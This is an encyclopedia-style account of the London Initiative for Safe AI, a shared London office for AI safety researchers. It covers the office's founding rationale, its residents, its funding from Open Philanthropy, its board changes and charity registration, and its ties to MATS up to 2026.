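MATS and other training programs were producing more capable researchers than existing organisations could hire, and LISA's founders were trying to solve this problem. Some graduates could get grants to work independently, but Fox and colleagues thought people were less productive without colleagues to motivate them and challenge their ideas. Others could start organisations, but they would need co-founders, employees and a legal structure for receiving grants before they could do much research.

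Staff at a shared office can take care of meals, equipment and meeting rooms so that each small group doesn't have to. Researchers can get help installing software, or spend ten minutes with someone who will look for flaws in a new idea. People who might work together can get to know each other first. Well-known speakers are also more likely to visit a building full of researchers than a company of three people. LISA's early speakers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

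LISA let a limited number of short-term visitors work there for free and charged long-term residents according to their circumstances. People who couldn't pay could still apply. The founders also planned to offer new groups fiscal sponsorship, as BERI had done for MATS.

The first residents included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception, and Leap Labs, a company working on interpretability. They also included ARENA, the MATS extension and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Some individual residents worked remotely for universities or companies.

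Some evidence suggests that sharing the space helped. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs met the company's first full-time research employee, a former ARENA participant, in the office. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo said that conversations there had led to several research collaborations. BlueDot found extra teachers at short notice for workshops with the British government. The founders had predicted benefits like these, and the examples are specific enough to be credible. But they come from testimonials that LISA collected itself, and four of the five people who wrote them sat on its advisory board. The testimonials also do not show how much work the residents would have done in ordinary offices.

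### Plans and risks

The founders wanted LISA to become a leading research centre within two years. They hoped it would help small organisations mature, support new research agendas and bring people into AI safety who would otherwise have had other careers. They also planned an annual fellowship for researchers who had already done promising work, for example at MATS. Fellows would report on their progress every three months and meet biweekly with LISA's research director. Fox's *Research Director at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* sought money for the fellowship and the office.

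The fellowship does not seem to have become a major part of LISA. By early 2025, LISA described the shared office as its "primary project", and the programs it listed as hosting were all run by other organisations.

Fox and colleagues discussed three ways LISA might fail. One was that the people it supported might achieve little. The founders would therefore back many different research agendas, check applicants' records and review residents' work regularly. They expected some of the ideas to fail and would take this as a sign that they were diversifying enough.

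LISA planned to rely on its advisory board, made up of people from its resident organisations and programs, to help assess new members. Board members understood the research and would share an office with those admitted, but they might also prefer people who thought as they did. The founders said they would guard against groupthink. They also planned to ask MATS mentors, PhD supervisors or employers for advice and references where applicable, which would bring in some outside opinions.

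They also worried that the best researchers would go to large AI companies, but said LISA would count it as a success if a resident got a safety job at one. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI Safety Institute had already hired people from the office. Counting such hires as successes is reasonable if the goal is to make AI safer, but it makes LISA harder to judge, because both keeping good researchers and losing them can count in its favour.

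The last risk was that the government's new institute might make LISA redundant. The founders replied that the institute evaluated the most advanced models, while LISA would house fundamental research. The distinction was less clear in practice, since Apollo also evaluated models and worked with the institute. A better reply is that researchers can benefit from an office even if the government is doing the same research.

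#### Objections from readers

Two readers of the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum raised more substantial concerns. One thought the founders' account of how LISA would make AI safer had too many steps for such a fast-moving field, and that the last steps depended on a single route. This reader suggested working directly with defence and emergency-planning bodies, and drawing up a critical path plan, as NASA had for the Apollo program. Such a plan finds the longest chain of tasks that depend on one another, because any delay there delays the whole project. The founders did not reply in the thread.

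Critical path planning fits LISA poorly because LISA's founders thought the most useful research agendas might not exist yet, whereas NASA knew what it had to build. Such a plan also includes a second route only if someone adds one. But the worry about speed is harder to dismiss, because research that begins with a conversation over lunch may take years to affect how companies build AI.

The other reader welcomed the office but questioned a target of 70% technical and 30% non-technical residents, arguing that legal and political researchers would be needed to turn technical findings into proposals that policymakers could use. Fox and colleagues agreed that such researchers were valuable and said there was no rigid split, since LISA would consider each application individually, but they did not commit to admitting more of them. They added that residents could bring visitors and that LISA expected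 to move to the Old Street area, which had good transport links and was near the technology companies at King's Cross.

### Grants from Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy is the largest known funder of both LISA and MATS. It first gave LISA £640,000 over two years for the shared office, probably in November 2023. It gave another £563,600 for general support in July 2024, according to Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI*. Its largest grant to LISA, £1,268,000, came in March 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI*.

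The first date is uncertain because Open Philanthropy mentioned "November 2023 support" without naming the amount when it made the July 2024 grant. It could have meant a separate $237,000 grant for general support, whose date is unclear. It more likely meant the £640,000 grant, which came from the same funding program as the July grant, while the $237,000 came from the program on risks from advanced AI. The four grants total about $3.4 million.

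Judging by its accounts, LISA seems to have needed the July 2024 money fairly urgently. Endole reports that it had five employees and only £25,770 in the bank at the end of June. Its total assets exceeded its debts by about £303,000, so it was not insolvent. Its non-cash assets may have included rent deposits, equipment or grant money it had not yet received.

### Smith's time on the board

Smith was a director of LISA's company until 25 July 2024, when he resigned together with Fox and Brozowski (listed in the filings as Michal Brzozowski). LISA adopted new articles, its governing rules, the same day. The Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* shows that LISA became a registered charity on 14 January 2025.

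The resignations may have been part of the preparation for charity status. The directors of a British charitable company are also its trustees, who are legally responsible for the charity and usually unpaid. Fox was LISA's research director, so he would have had good reason to leave the board if he wanted to keep a paid job there. This explains Smith's resignation less well, because his main job was at MATS, and Kidd, who had the same job there, stayed on LISA's board. Perhaps they thought MATS needed only one seat, but neither is known to have explained the decision.

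In May 2026 the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* listed six trustees: Charles Ciumei (a senior barrister who chairs the board), Connor Campbell, Adam Gleave, Kidd, David Norman and Andrew Sutton. Smith was not among them, so The Org's description of him as a LISA board member is out of date. MATS's biographies also call Kidd a co-founder and board member of LISA, but Smith only a co-founder.

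Smith's title of co-founder is better supported at LISA than at MATS. He was on LISA's first announced team and was a director for at least part of its first 13 months. His work there is much less clear, because no public document credits him with a particular task. The Org lists him in San Francisco, and LISA had its own staff in London, so he probably didn't manage the office day to day. He may have helped set up the company or worked out what MATS needed from it.

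LISA's purposes also changed to fit its new legal status as a charity. The founders had described its mission as supporting individual researchers and small organisations, but a charity must benefit the public and can't exist mainly to help its tenants. Its registered purposes are to advance education in AI safety, including by publishing useful research, and to protect the public by contributing to the safe development and regulation of AI.

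In early 2025, LISA advertised for a chief executive, at a salary of £95,000 to £125,000, who would manage five full-time staff, run admissions and report to the trustees. LISA had received most of its known grants from one funder, and it wanted someone who could find more donors and other sources of income. It is unclear who got the job.

### LISA and MATS in 2026

LISA's office is at 25 Holywell Row, near Old Street. At the time of the chief executive search, it housed Apollo, BlueDot and people affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities. Several research programs also used it, including the MATS extension.

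Some of those programs have continued at LISA. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in AI safety and governance, worked from there between February and April 2026, according to Harvard FAS Career Services. LASR Labs, which puts participants in teams of three or four to write a research paper, chose LISA for its summer 2026 program and plans to return for winter 2027. LASR Labs reported that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted half the papers from its spring 2025 cohort.

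LISA also holds public events. In spring 2026 it listed a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and a talk on automating research into AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. BlueDot helped run two hackathons there, one on making material about AI risk and one on removing barriers to AI safety work.

MATS, however, seems to have moved its London base out of LISA. MATS's 2026 job advert *Office Manager (London)* refers to "our Central Street, London office", which is not LISA's address. MATS probably moved after early 2025, when LISA still listed the MATS extension among its residents. Some fellows may still use LISA's desks.

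A larger extension phase would explain the move. About 16 fellows worked at LISA in spring 2024. MATS's *Program Manager* puts recent extension cohorts at 70 to 80, split between London, Berkeley and remote work. Some fellows also work in London during the main program. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* offered that option to people with British mentors and to anyone who couldn't get a US visa.

The two organisations still have close ties. Kidd remains a LISA trustee, and Campbell, who joined LISA's board on 19 March 2026, is very probably the Connor Campbell on MATS's board. Smith has no known formal role at LISA.
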